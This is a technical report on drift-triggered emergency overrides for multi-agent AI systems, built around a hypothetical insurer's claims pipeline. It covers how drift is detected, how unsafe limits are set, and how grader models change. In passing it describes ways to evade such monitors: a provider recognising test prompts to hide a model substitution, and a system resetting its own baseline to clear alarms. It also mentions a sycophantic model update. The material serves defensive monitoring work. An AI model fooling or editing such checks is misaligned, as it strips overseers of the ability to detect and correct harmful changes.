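# Emergency overrides triggered by output drift after a model change in AI orchestration systems

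## What a drift-triggered override is and what it is made of

A drift-triggered override is an automatic mechanism that stops or redirects an AI system's work when a change to one of its models has shifted the system's outputs far enough to cause harm. It is part of an orchestration system, which is software that divides a task among several AI models, agents (models that can use tools and take actions) and ordinary programs, and passes results from one to the next. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* that agents now send emails, transfer money and modify databases for their users. A bad output can therefore lead to a harmful action before anyone checks it. The underlying models change often, and some changes make them worse. OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update three days after release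 because it flattered users and fuelled their anger, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### How one altered model reaches the later steps

In a hypothetical insurer's claims system, an orchestrator sends 10,000 claims a day through three agents in a row. A reading agent extracts the facts from the documents, a policy-checking agent works out what the policy covers, and a payment agent pays. Under the approved model, 0.5% of claims end in a wrong payment, or 50 a day. After an update, the rate rises to 1.5%, or 150 a day. Staff can reverse at most 150 wrong payments a day, so the update leaves them no spare capacity.

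A change to a single agent is enough to cause this. If the reading agent starts to read 1,400 as 14,000, the policy-checking agent will check the wrong figure and the payment agent will pay it, even though both are working correctly.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how easily such an error can be detected as it passes from one agent to the next. They built a chain of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer) that answered questions about company filings, with each agent receiving only the text the previous one had written. After the first stage, they planted 346 false figures. A separate model, auditing the text without access to the true values, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. Detection fell because the later text is harder to check. A wrong cost figure can be looked up, but checking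 "costs rose 8.3%" requires working backwards, and little is left to check once the writer has turned it into a paragraph about supply chains.

Errors do not always get through. An agent that receives bad information may reject it, revise it or adopt it, as *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) points out, and the layout of the system then determines who receives the result. When errors do get through, they can travel some distance before anyone could notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its visible symptom. (These were all failures, so the figure gives no idea how often a later agent catches the problem.)

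The possible damage can be traced by drawing the system as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) does this for a simulated bank with 17 agents. When one agent fails its tests, every agent that can be reached from it along the arrows becomes suspect. In the simulation, six agents became suspect this way and the other ten kept running. The reachable agents mark the upper limit of the damage, and the actual damage may be smaller. In the claims system, a change to the reading agent makes all three steps suspect, while a change to the payment agent affects only the last.

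### What counts as a model change

A model change is any alteration to the model as served. It can be a new version, fine-tuning (further training on selected data), compression, a reworded system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), different routing or new serving software.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they happen. Changes at the model layer alter the weights, the numbers that training produced. Quantization, for example, stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Changes at the system layer leave the weights alone and alter what surrounds them: prompts, safety classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, routing, or how much computation each answer may use. Changes at the surface layer include differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface (API), and the substitution of one model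 for another in the middle of a session.

System-layer changes are easy to underrate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product in spring 2026 to three of them. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and told users in the product. On March 26, it shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of certain sessions. On April 16, it added a system prompt line that capped response length, then removed it four days later after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of these changes affected people using the same models through the API.

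The lowered effort setting was an announced change. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent when it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. Some silent changes are accidents, which the provider cannot announce beforehand because nobody decided to make them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults. Starting on August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error far more frequent, and it affected 16% of requests at the worst hour. The other two faults were a server misconfiguration, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug.

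In a middle case, the provider publishes the change but the name in the customer's code stays the same. The model behind the name "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Only two of the nine providers they examined publish a central list that maps such names to exact versions, and none lets an outsider verify that the model being served is the one in the safety report. Behaviour under a fixed name can change a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed.

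### What output drift is not

Output drift is a measurable difference between the system's outputs after a model change and those of an approved baseline on comparable inputs. The definition specifies a model change and comparable inputs because the literature also uses "drift" for several other things, which call for different responses.

Suppose a hailstorm sends the insurer a wave of unusual claims, and wrong payments rise to 1.5% even though no model has changed. Going back to the model used before the storm would achieve nothing, because that model is still running. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies a provider's silent update and a shift in incoming cases as separate sub-classes of "model drift". That grouping suits a monitoring team, which wants to know about both, but it is a poor basis for an override. Comparing how the old and new configurations handle the same claims distinguishes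 the two.

Output drift can also be confused with an agent losing track of its goal during one long task. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, call this goal drift and give the example of an agent that identifies the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe a related problem, constraint drift, in which a safety rule weakens as agents summarise and delegate. The terms are used inconsistently. El Hamraoui and colleagues use "behavioral drift" for an agent that strays from its task mid-run, while Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, use it for changes that follow a provider's update. Goal drift can occur without a model change, so the baseline will contain some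 of it. If an update makes goal drift more frequent, the increase is output drift.

Drift also differs from a change in capability. Capability is what a model can do, which benchmarks try to measure, while drift is a difference in what the system does with its ordinary work. A model can become more capable and still do worse at that work. Chishti and colleagues cite earlier work on "negative flips", specific tasks on which a newer and generally better model does worse. Drift can also be an improvement. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. This share would rise if the new model correctly declined claims that the old one had wrongly paid, so *RADE* treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the requests concerned, not as a failure.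 *RADE* also warns that the statistic misses any change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. In the claims system, it would record no difference between "pay 1,400" and "pay 14,000".

### The five parts of an override

Software that detects drift in model outputs already exists, but "detection alone is not governance", as Chishti and colleagues put it. Somebody still has to decide which changes matter for the application, how much deviation is tolerable, and what happens when the system exceeds that limit. An override encodes these decisions in advance. It has five parts: a baseline, a measurement, a trip rule, an action and a restart rule. The design in *Recursive Governance* is a useful example because it has a counterpart for each of them.

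The baseline is the recorded behaviour of an approved configuration. Narayanan and Nagaraj build theirs from written reasoning. For the riskiest agents, they require at least 500 sample runs, and people must have reviewed at least a tenth of them. Software converts each run's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and the average of these embeddings is the baseline. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) explicitly requires that the running system must not be able to edit its baseline. Otherwise, the system could clear any alarm by resetting the baseline to match its new behaviour.

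The measurement compares recent behaviour with the baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj take the average embedding of recent production runs and compute how much its direction differs from the baseline's. This measures the model's stated reasoning rather than its outputs, and they acknowledge that stated reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. For the insurer, a more direct measure would be the share of claims that end in a wrong payment, with a baseline of 0.5%.

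The trip rule sets how large and how certain the measured difference must be to prompt action. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels. Above a threshold, a person reviews a sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. Above one and a half times that threshold, or if the first flag stays open too long, the agent goes into quarantine.

The override then has to act, and the broad choices are to halt (take no new work and bring work in progress to a safe state), to reroute cases to another model, a simpler program or a person, or to roll back to the previous approved configuration. The action also needs a scope. Quarantine in *Recursive Governance* extends to every agent downstream of the one that failed. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) covers a much lower-stakes case, starting a later step before the earlier one has finished, and allows the system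 to turn this off for one connection between two agents or for all connections.

The restart rule defines what must happen before the stopped configuration returns to service. *Recursive Governance* requires the agent to pass its full set of validation tests again. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, the rule depends on how long the drift lasts. If the drift estimate falls back below its threshold within a set window, the system's own recovery procedure may handle the halt. Otherwise, an authority outside the running system makes the decision.

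Narayanan and Nagaraj report that their complete loop of this kind cleanly separated drifting agents from healthy ones, but they tested it in a simulation and injected the drift themselves. The result shows that the parts work together, but it isn't evidence of how well the loop would work on live agents.

Both *Recursive Governance* and *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution* also respond to announced model changes without waiting for drift. The first suspends an agent and voids its baseline as soon as its provider reports a new model version. The second moves every affected connection into "shadow mode", a trial run whose results do not count, for 24 hours. This seems sensible where it is practical, but it relies on the provider reporting the change. After an unannounced update, only measured drift can trigger the override.

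### How it differs from a filter and from a stop button

A filter examines one output at a time and passes or blocks it. Each of the insurer's 150 wrong payments may look ordinary, with a real policyholder and a plausible amount, as did each of the 50 before the update. The rate of wrong payments changed, which a filter cannot detect by examining each payment separately.

Filters on final outputs have a further weakness in a chain of agents. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report with no checking, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with the same check at every handover. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the end check, which could only detect errors, while the handover checks also passed corrections to the next agent. Li and colleagues add that a final answer can look harmless even though a leak has already happened in a message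 between agents or a call to an outside tool. The insurer would still want a filter as well as an override, because only the filter can block a single bad payment before the money moves. An override needs a run of cases before it has any evidence, and some of those cases will have done their damage by then.

An override trips without waiting for anyone's approval, whereas a stop button needs a person to notice the problem, believe it and press. When developers complained in March 2023 that GPT-4 had changed, the discovery came through forum posts about 168 hours after the change began, and no monitoring alert had fired, according to *Evaluation Blindness*. For the insurer, a week's delay at 100 additional wrong payments a day would mean 700 wrong payments.

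A drift-triggered override can only trip on what its designers chose to measure. In both the 2025 and the 2026 episodes at Anthropic, users complained while the company's evaluations failed to show the problem. An override built on those evaluations would not have tripped, which is a good reason to keep the manual button.

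## Measuring how a model change has altered the outputs

A model change may have no meaningful effect on outputs, or may change them without causing harm. In a system that pays insurance claims, for example, the numbers inside the model may shift slightly if the provider moves it to different servers, while every payment stays the same. An update might reword every letter to policyholders but leave the payments correct. An override should therefore depend on three separate checks: whether the model has changed, whether its outputs have changed, and whether harmful outcomes have become more common. Checking the model costs very little and can be done every hour. Counting harmful outcomes is slow and expensive, but it bears most directly on whether to stop paying claims.

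### Has the model changed?

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of a word) from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities (log probabilities) along with the text. These carry much more information than the text alone. For example, after an update the model may still choose the same word, but with a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.90.

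Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. They had to deal with the fact that log probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model, because providers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines. Their test allows for this by comparing averages:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this several times (ten, in their experiments).
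2. Do the same again later.
3. For each token that appears in either set of responses, work out its average log probability before and after. If a response leaves a token out, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. The result is S.
5. Pool all the responses, shuffle them into two random groups of equal size, and compute S again. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

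Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −2.0 before the change and −0.8, −1.0 and −2.1 after it. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so their mean, S, is 0.2. If the model had not changed, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them would often give an S of at least 0.2. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

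Fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, so they also affect its responses to unrelated prompts. This is why a one-letter prompt can reveal a change in a model that reads insurance claims.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models and used them to compare the accuracy of their test with that of two others. The accuracy figure below, AUC, is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

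| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The top two methods clearly differ in cost, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain. Log-probability tracking was also clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra quiz needed one in 16 to be removed. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning.

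The team then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm whether an endpoint had really changed, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens.

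The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A one-token test also misses changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a setting that cuts answers short. A test sent straight to the model bypasses whatever the customer has built around it. Such a test would have missed all three of the 2026 changes to Anthropic's coding product, which did not affect the API.

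*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects model changes without log probabilities. It runs the model at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Most prompts then produce the same answer every time, even after a small change to the model. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are nearly tied, and the answer switches between them from one request to the next. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

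These prompts, which the authors call border inputs, are fairly easy to find. B3IT sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later collects three new answers to each. With only three answers, an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. B3IT therefore averages over the five prompts, and in live monitoring the authors counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

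On this basis they found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best rival that did not use log probabilities reached 0.88 for $67. They found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The prompts are specific to each model and may need replacing after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

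An alert at this level is a good reason to run more thorough tests, which is how Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their 2025 method, but not a good reason to stop paying claims. The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, so an insurer with its three agents on three different endpoints could expect two or three alerts a year, some of them caused only by new hardware.

The lack of an alert doesn't prove that the model is the same, either. A provider that wanted to hide a substitution could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an evaluation of output-based tests which concluded that software alone can't reliably detect subtle substitutions. The tests are more useful for catching accidents and routine updates, which nobody is trying to disguise.

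### Have the outputs changed?

To find out whether a change affects its own work, the insurer can run a fixed set of past claims through both versions and calculate the drift measure from *RADE*, the share of differing outcomes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's ordinary work, gₜ(x) is the outcome that the old version chooses, and gₜ₊₁(x) is the outcome that the new version chooses. Suppose the insurer tries both versions on 200 claims, and each version can pay a claim, decline it or refer it to staff:

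| | New version pays | New version declines | New version refers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version pays | 144 | 2 | 4 | 150 |
| Old version declines | 5 | 24 | 1 | 30 |
| Old version refers | 6 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 155 | 26 | 19 | 200 |

The versions agree on 182 claims and disagree on 18, so D is 18/200, or 9%. The totals alone would suggest a much smaller change, since paid claims rose only from 150 to 155. Staff would probably start with the 11 claims that only the new version pays, because those would cost extra money. They would also need a separate correctness score, as *RADE* recommends, to catch any change in the amounts for the 144 claims that both versions pay.

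Some of the 9% may be due to chance, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. The insurer can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the same 200 claims. If the two runs differ on 8 claims, or 4%, the update accounts for roughly the other five percentage points.

The number of repeats needed depends on the task. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, suggests running a small pilot, dividing the variance between repeated answers to one question by the variance between questions, and multiplying by four. With that many runs, 80% of the variation in the averaged results reflects real differences between questions. In Żatuchin's data, one or two runs were enough for 250 distinct questions, but five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27 for five wordings of a single question. The data all concern brand recommendations, and the paper corrects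 an earlier version that relied partly on synthetic data, so the insurer should use the formula but not the numbers.

Differences in format need a separate check because the next step in a chain is often an ordinary program that requires input in a fixed form. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. The database and login code was stable across models, but the responses to tasks that required structured output were not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in additional metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and some models added explanations after being told to return only code. If the insurer's reading agent did something similar, the payment agent might fail to find an amount that the reading agent had read correctly.

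In this small study, the authors ran each prompt three to five times by hand, through a web interface that doesn't show exact version numbers, and they don't report failure rates. One function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they take as a sign of a silent change. With so few runs, the failure could easily have been chance, a possibility they acknowledge in general terms. The study gives good reason to test each type of output separately, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how often an update will break something.

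People have mistaken a change in output format for a loss of ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the June version had started adding text around its code, and that the study had tested only whether the whole answer ran as it stood, not whether the code inside it was correct. They found evidence of changed behaviour but none of lost ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou calls it very difficult to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

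(Chishti and colleagues cite the same fall as drift without any version change. In fact OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate, dated snapshots.)

A program that runs GPT-4's code automatically will break if the code arrives with extra text, even if the code itself is correct. The insurer should therefore score each output twice, once as it arrives and once with any extra text removed. If only the first score falls, a new prompt or a more tolerant parser may fix the problem. If both fall, the new version is worse at the task, and the insurer has a reason to go back to the old one.

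### Have harmful outcomes become more common?

The insurer can count wrong payments from its own records or from graded samples. Records of payments sent, payments reversed and complaints upheld are easy to collect, but they arrive late and miss some errors more than others. For example, a policyholder who is owed 1,400 and receives 14,000 is less likely to complain than one who is owed 14,000 and receives 1,400. Grading avoids this bias because someone picks claims at random and works out what each should have paid.

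Wrong payments are rare, so the samples have to be large. In a random sample of 200 claims, the approved model will produce one wrong payment on average and the altered model three. But about 8% of samples from the approved model will contain three or more wrong payments, and about 42% of samples from the altered model will contain fewer than three. Anyone relying on a daily sample of this size would often draw the wrong conclusion.

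An overall rate can also hide a problem that affects only one kind of case. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic within a stream of assistant responses. A monitor that pooled all the topics missed the drop at every sampling rate Li tried, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same rates. The insurer might separate storm claims from car claims, and large payments from small ones. According to *RADE*, even a tiny loss of average accuracy can be harmful if it falls mainly on rare, serious cases.

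### Why both versions should handle the same claims

If a model update and a hailstorm arrive in the same week, only running the old and new versions on the same insurance claims can separate their effects. If both versions get 1.5% of the storm claims wrong, the storm has made the claims harder to process. If the old version gets 0.5% wrong and the new one 1.5%, the update caused the extra errors.

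A paired comparison also yields more evidence from the same number of claims. Suppose both versions process the same 2,000 claims. Both versions fail on the same eight claims, the old version alone fails on two more, and the new version alone fails on another 22, for totals of 10 and 30 errors. Only the 24 claims on which one version succeeds and the other fails help show which is better, and the new version fails on 22 of them. If the two versions were equally reliable, each of these 24 claims would be like a coin toss, and a result at least this bad for the new version would occur about once in 56,000 such comparisons.

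During the replay, the payment agent should propose payments without sending them. Tools such as the policy database should return their original answers, or a change in the database will look like a change in the model.

The old version also has to be available, and often it won't be. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that providers may retire or update models without notice. After a silent update, the customer can no longer run the old version. The insurer can prepare by saving the approved version's outputs on a fixed set of claims while it still has access. Saved outputs allow a paired comparison on those claims, but they cannot show how the old version would have handled the storm claims.

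### When the grading model changes

Few companies can afford to have staff grade thousands of cases, so many use another language model as the grader. That model can change too. An update to it could triple the number of payments marked as wrong even if the payments were the same, and an override that relied on those marks would stop a system that was working correctly.

A model change can shift outputs by a very large amount. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how successive versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same research papers. Told to accept roughly the top 30%, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from accepted to rejected, and none went the other way. Changing the instructions or the surrounding software moved each model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions stayed between 43 and 79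 points.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays. Severity shifted in all five, but in no consistent direction, so a fixed correction is unlikely to work. Even within one model family, a standard measure of agreement between raters rose from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and fell from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals, and found that a grader can change in ways that need different repairs. Qwen's scores mostly rose together, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and recalibrating can correct that kind of shift on average. Gemma's new version gave weak proposals lower scores and strong ones higher scores, so no single correction would work and the old cases need rescoring. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same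 score, which made it useless for this task.

A manager who read a few of the Mistral model's explanations would have missed the failure, because the model still wrote a specific, sensible explanation for each proposal before giving its usual score. The same version still distinguished good from bad when it reviewed code, so a grader needs testing on the kind of case it will grade.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader before it scores anything important, using about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of cases. The test checks first for a collapse in the scores, then for a change in ranking, and then for a uniform shift. They chose the thresholds partly after seeing their data, but kept them fixed for the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test correctly identified a uniform shift towards strictness, but it underestimated how often the two versions would place a case on different sides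 of the cut-off. This happened for 12.5% of the 48 test cases, but for 33% of a larger pool. Recalibration reduced the 33% to 19%, which is still a lot if each disagreement concerns a payment.

Li's method is designed for cases where the provider updates the grader silently, which a test before adoption can't catch. The monitor keeps a fixed set of items that people have already graded, and the current grader scores one of them at regular intervals. The items and the human grades never change, so any change in the gap between the human grades and the grader's scores must come from the grader. For the insurer, the set would consist of past claims, each with the system's original output and the correct payment.

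Li tested this on simulated streams built from real grading data, in which the grader scored one of 200 fixed items at every fifth step. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the product monitor only checked for falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test, and the monitor wrongly attributed its effect to the product in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none of 120 on the second.

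The fixed items have to be scored often enough to detect a change in the grader before the product monitor raises its alarm. In a test with an artificial shift in the grader, Li used 50 fixed items and scored one at every twentieth step, and the product monitor usually raised its alarm first. On the first dataset, the method then attributed 48 of 60 changes to the product when only the grader had changed. The better-supplied version cost about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every item.

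If both alarms go off close together, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader, because a changed grader makes the product alarm untrustworthy. But the product may have got worse at the same time, as it had in half of the runs with the stricter prompt. An override that treated "the grader changed" as an all-clear would let that harm continue. Before deciding that the payments are sound, the insurer would do better to have staff grade a sample of recent payments, or to have one version of the grader score both the saved outputs and the new ones.

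## Deciding how much drift is unsafe

The unsafe limit is the amount of drift, or the rate of harmful outputs, that the system's owner will not accept. Statistics can estimate how far a system's outputs have moved, but they can't determine this limit, which must be based on the damage that wrong outputs do and how much of that damage people can repair.

### Working back from the harm

The insurer's staff can reverse 150 wrong payments a day. Out of 10,000 daily claims, that is 1.5%, the highest error rate they can keep up with. At 1.7%, for example, 20 wrong payments a day would be left over, or 600 after a month.

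The insurer should record the limit as 150 wrong payments a day, because the staff's capacity stays the same when the number of claims changes, and recalculate the percentage whenever it does. If a storm doubled the volume to 20,000 claims a day, the limit would fall from 1.5% of claims to 0.75%.

The calculation also assumes that a reversed payment does no lasting harm. That may be true for the insurer, but a policyholder who receives too little after a storm can't repair the roof until the correction arrives. *RADE* argues for counting the damage to everyone a failure affects. Otherwise, a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate. On that view, 1.5% is the highest limit the insurer could defend. It may want a lower one, though that would cause more unnecessary stops. *RADE* adds that operators gain from loose limits, so they should not set them alone.

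A significance test can't determine how much drift is unsafe. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its credit model and are 50.5% men now. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which is strong evidence of a change, but hardly any banker would care about a change that small. The insurer needs to know whether a difference is real and whether it is large enough to matter. Sequential tests, which re-examine the evidence as cases arrive, take the largest acceptable difference as an input, called the tolerance parameter.

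### Fixed limits and limits per update

Drift measurements often compare a new version with the one before it, so it is tempting to limit the change that any single update may cause. Suppose the insurer allows each update to add up to 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrong payments, and four updates in a row each add 0.3:

| Version | Wrong payments | Per day | Change since last version | Change since approved version |
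|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.5% | 50 | | |
| Update 1 | 0.8% | 80 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Update 2 | 1.1% | 110 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Update 3 | 1.4% | 140 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Update 4 | 1.7% | 170 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The per-update rule never trips, even though the staff can no longer keep up after the fourth update. A fixed limit of 1.5% trips at that point.

If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, a series of small losses can end in a poor drug, a pattern medical statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They scored each version on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could lose up to 5 percentage points on one measure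 if it improved the other. Each simulated update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update with the latest approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values. Rules that compared it with every version approved so far limited the decline.

Comparing updates only with the first version has a drawback too. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By then the first version was so much worse than the later ones that the rule worked little better than approving everything, and quality rose and fell. The insurer could likewise see one update cut wrong payments to 0.2% and a later one raise them to 1.2% without crossing the fixed limit. Staff could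 still cope, but the insurer would have lost a large improvement without noticing.

One of the rules that Feng and colleagues propose keeps a separate benchmark, which a new version replaces only after it is shown to be better, not merely close enough. The error guarantees depend on a steady stream of similar cases, so an event that suddenly changes the cases, such as a hailstorm, would undermine them. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) sets out to address this weakness.

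British insurers already face the problem of accumulating changes in the models that calculate how much capital they must hold. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Internal model change policy* (2018) encourages insurers to define when a series of minor changes amounts to a major one, which needs the regulator's approval. As a starting point, it suggests adding up the sizes of the changes without letting increases and decreases cancel out, and restarting the total each year or after an approved major change.

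The four updates in the claims system add up to 1.2 points, more than the 1.0 point between the baseline and the limit, so this method would also flag the fourth update. The yearly restart would be dangerous, however. If it came just after the third update, the count would return to zero with wrong payments already at 1.4%, and the next full point of drift would take them to 2.4%. The regulator has some protection against this because insurers also send it a quarterly summary of their minor changes. An older statement by the same regulator, as JD Supra describes it, tied new baseline measurements to events instead: the model's approval, a change in the firm's risks, or a model change with a material effect.

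The insurer's baseline should therefore be a version that it has deliberately approved, not whichever version ran last. It can reasonably replace the baseline when a new version has proved better on the same claims. It may also have to replace it when the provider retires the old version or the work changes. In that case, the drift so far should carry over. If the 0.8% version becomes the new baseline, the insurer has used 0.3 of its allowed 1.0 point of drift and has 0.7 left. The limit of 150 payments a day stays the same when the baseline changes. The insurer has good reason to raise it only if the harm changes, for example because it has hired more staff to reverse payments.

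### Separate limits for different consequences

A limit on the number of wrong payments counts an error of 14 the same as an error of 14,000, and it works only if staff can reverse both, so some failures need their own limits. When the damage has a defensible price, *RADE* multiplies that price by the probability of the failure and weighs the result against the system's benefits. For each severe harm, it instead sets a maximum probability that applies regardless of the benefits.

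With some assumed figures for losses, the insurer's limits might look like this:

| Kind of event | Example | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible error | A wrong payment that staff can reverse | 150 a day (1.5%) | Staff capacity |
| Irreversible action | A payment to a stranger who has already withdrawn the money | 2 a day (0.02%) | A tolerable loss of 10,000 a day, at about 5,000 each |
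| Event of which one is enough | A medical report sent to an outsider | The first confirmed case | No acceptable number |

Waiting to estimate a rate makes little sense for leaked medical reports. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 claim in 100,000 leads to a leak, the insurer would have to process about 300,000 claims without one, which takes a month. It is simpler to stop at the first confirmed leak and check whether the update caused it.

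Preventing large single losses requires a limit on the action itself. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose two ceilings for agents that can spend a company's money. An action above the first ceiling goes to a person for approval, however confident the agent is. The second ceiling caps the total value of the agent's actions over a rolling period, because many small actions can add up to a large loss. An agent that exceeds this total is halted until someone has reviewed it. If the insurer set the first ceiling at 10,000, a claim for 1,400 that the reading agent misread as 14,000 would go to a member of staff before any payment. Both ceilings limit the damage while evidence for an override is still accumulating, although neither measures drift.

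To sort actions into classes like these, the insurer could borrow from Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), who in *SAFETYDRIFT* rate an agent's situation on three dimensions:

- **Data exposure:** the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, from none up to passwords and other credentials.
- **Tool access:** the most powerful tool it has used, from reading files up to sending data over a network.
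- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo what it has done.

Twelve rules turn the combination into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Reading sensitive data is a mild risk by itself, but reading it and then sending something irreversibly over a network counts as a violation. The insurer would have to rewrite that last rule, because a payment agent would break it whenever it read a medical report and then made a correct but irreversible payment.

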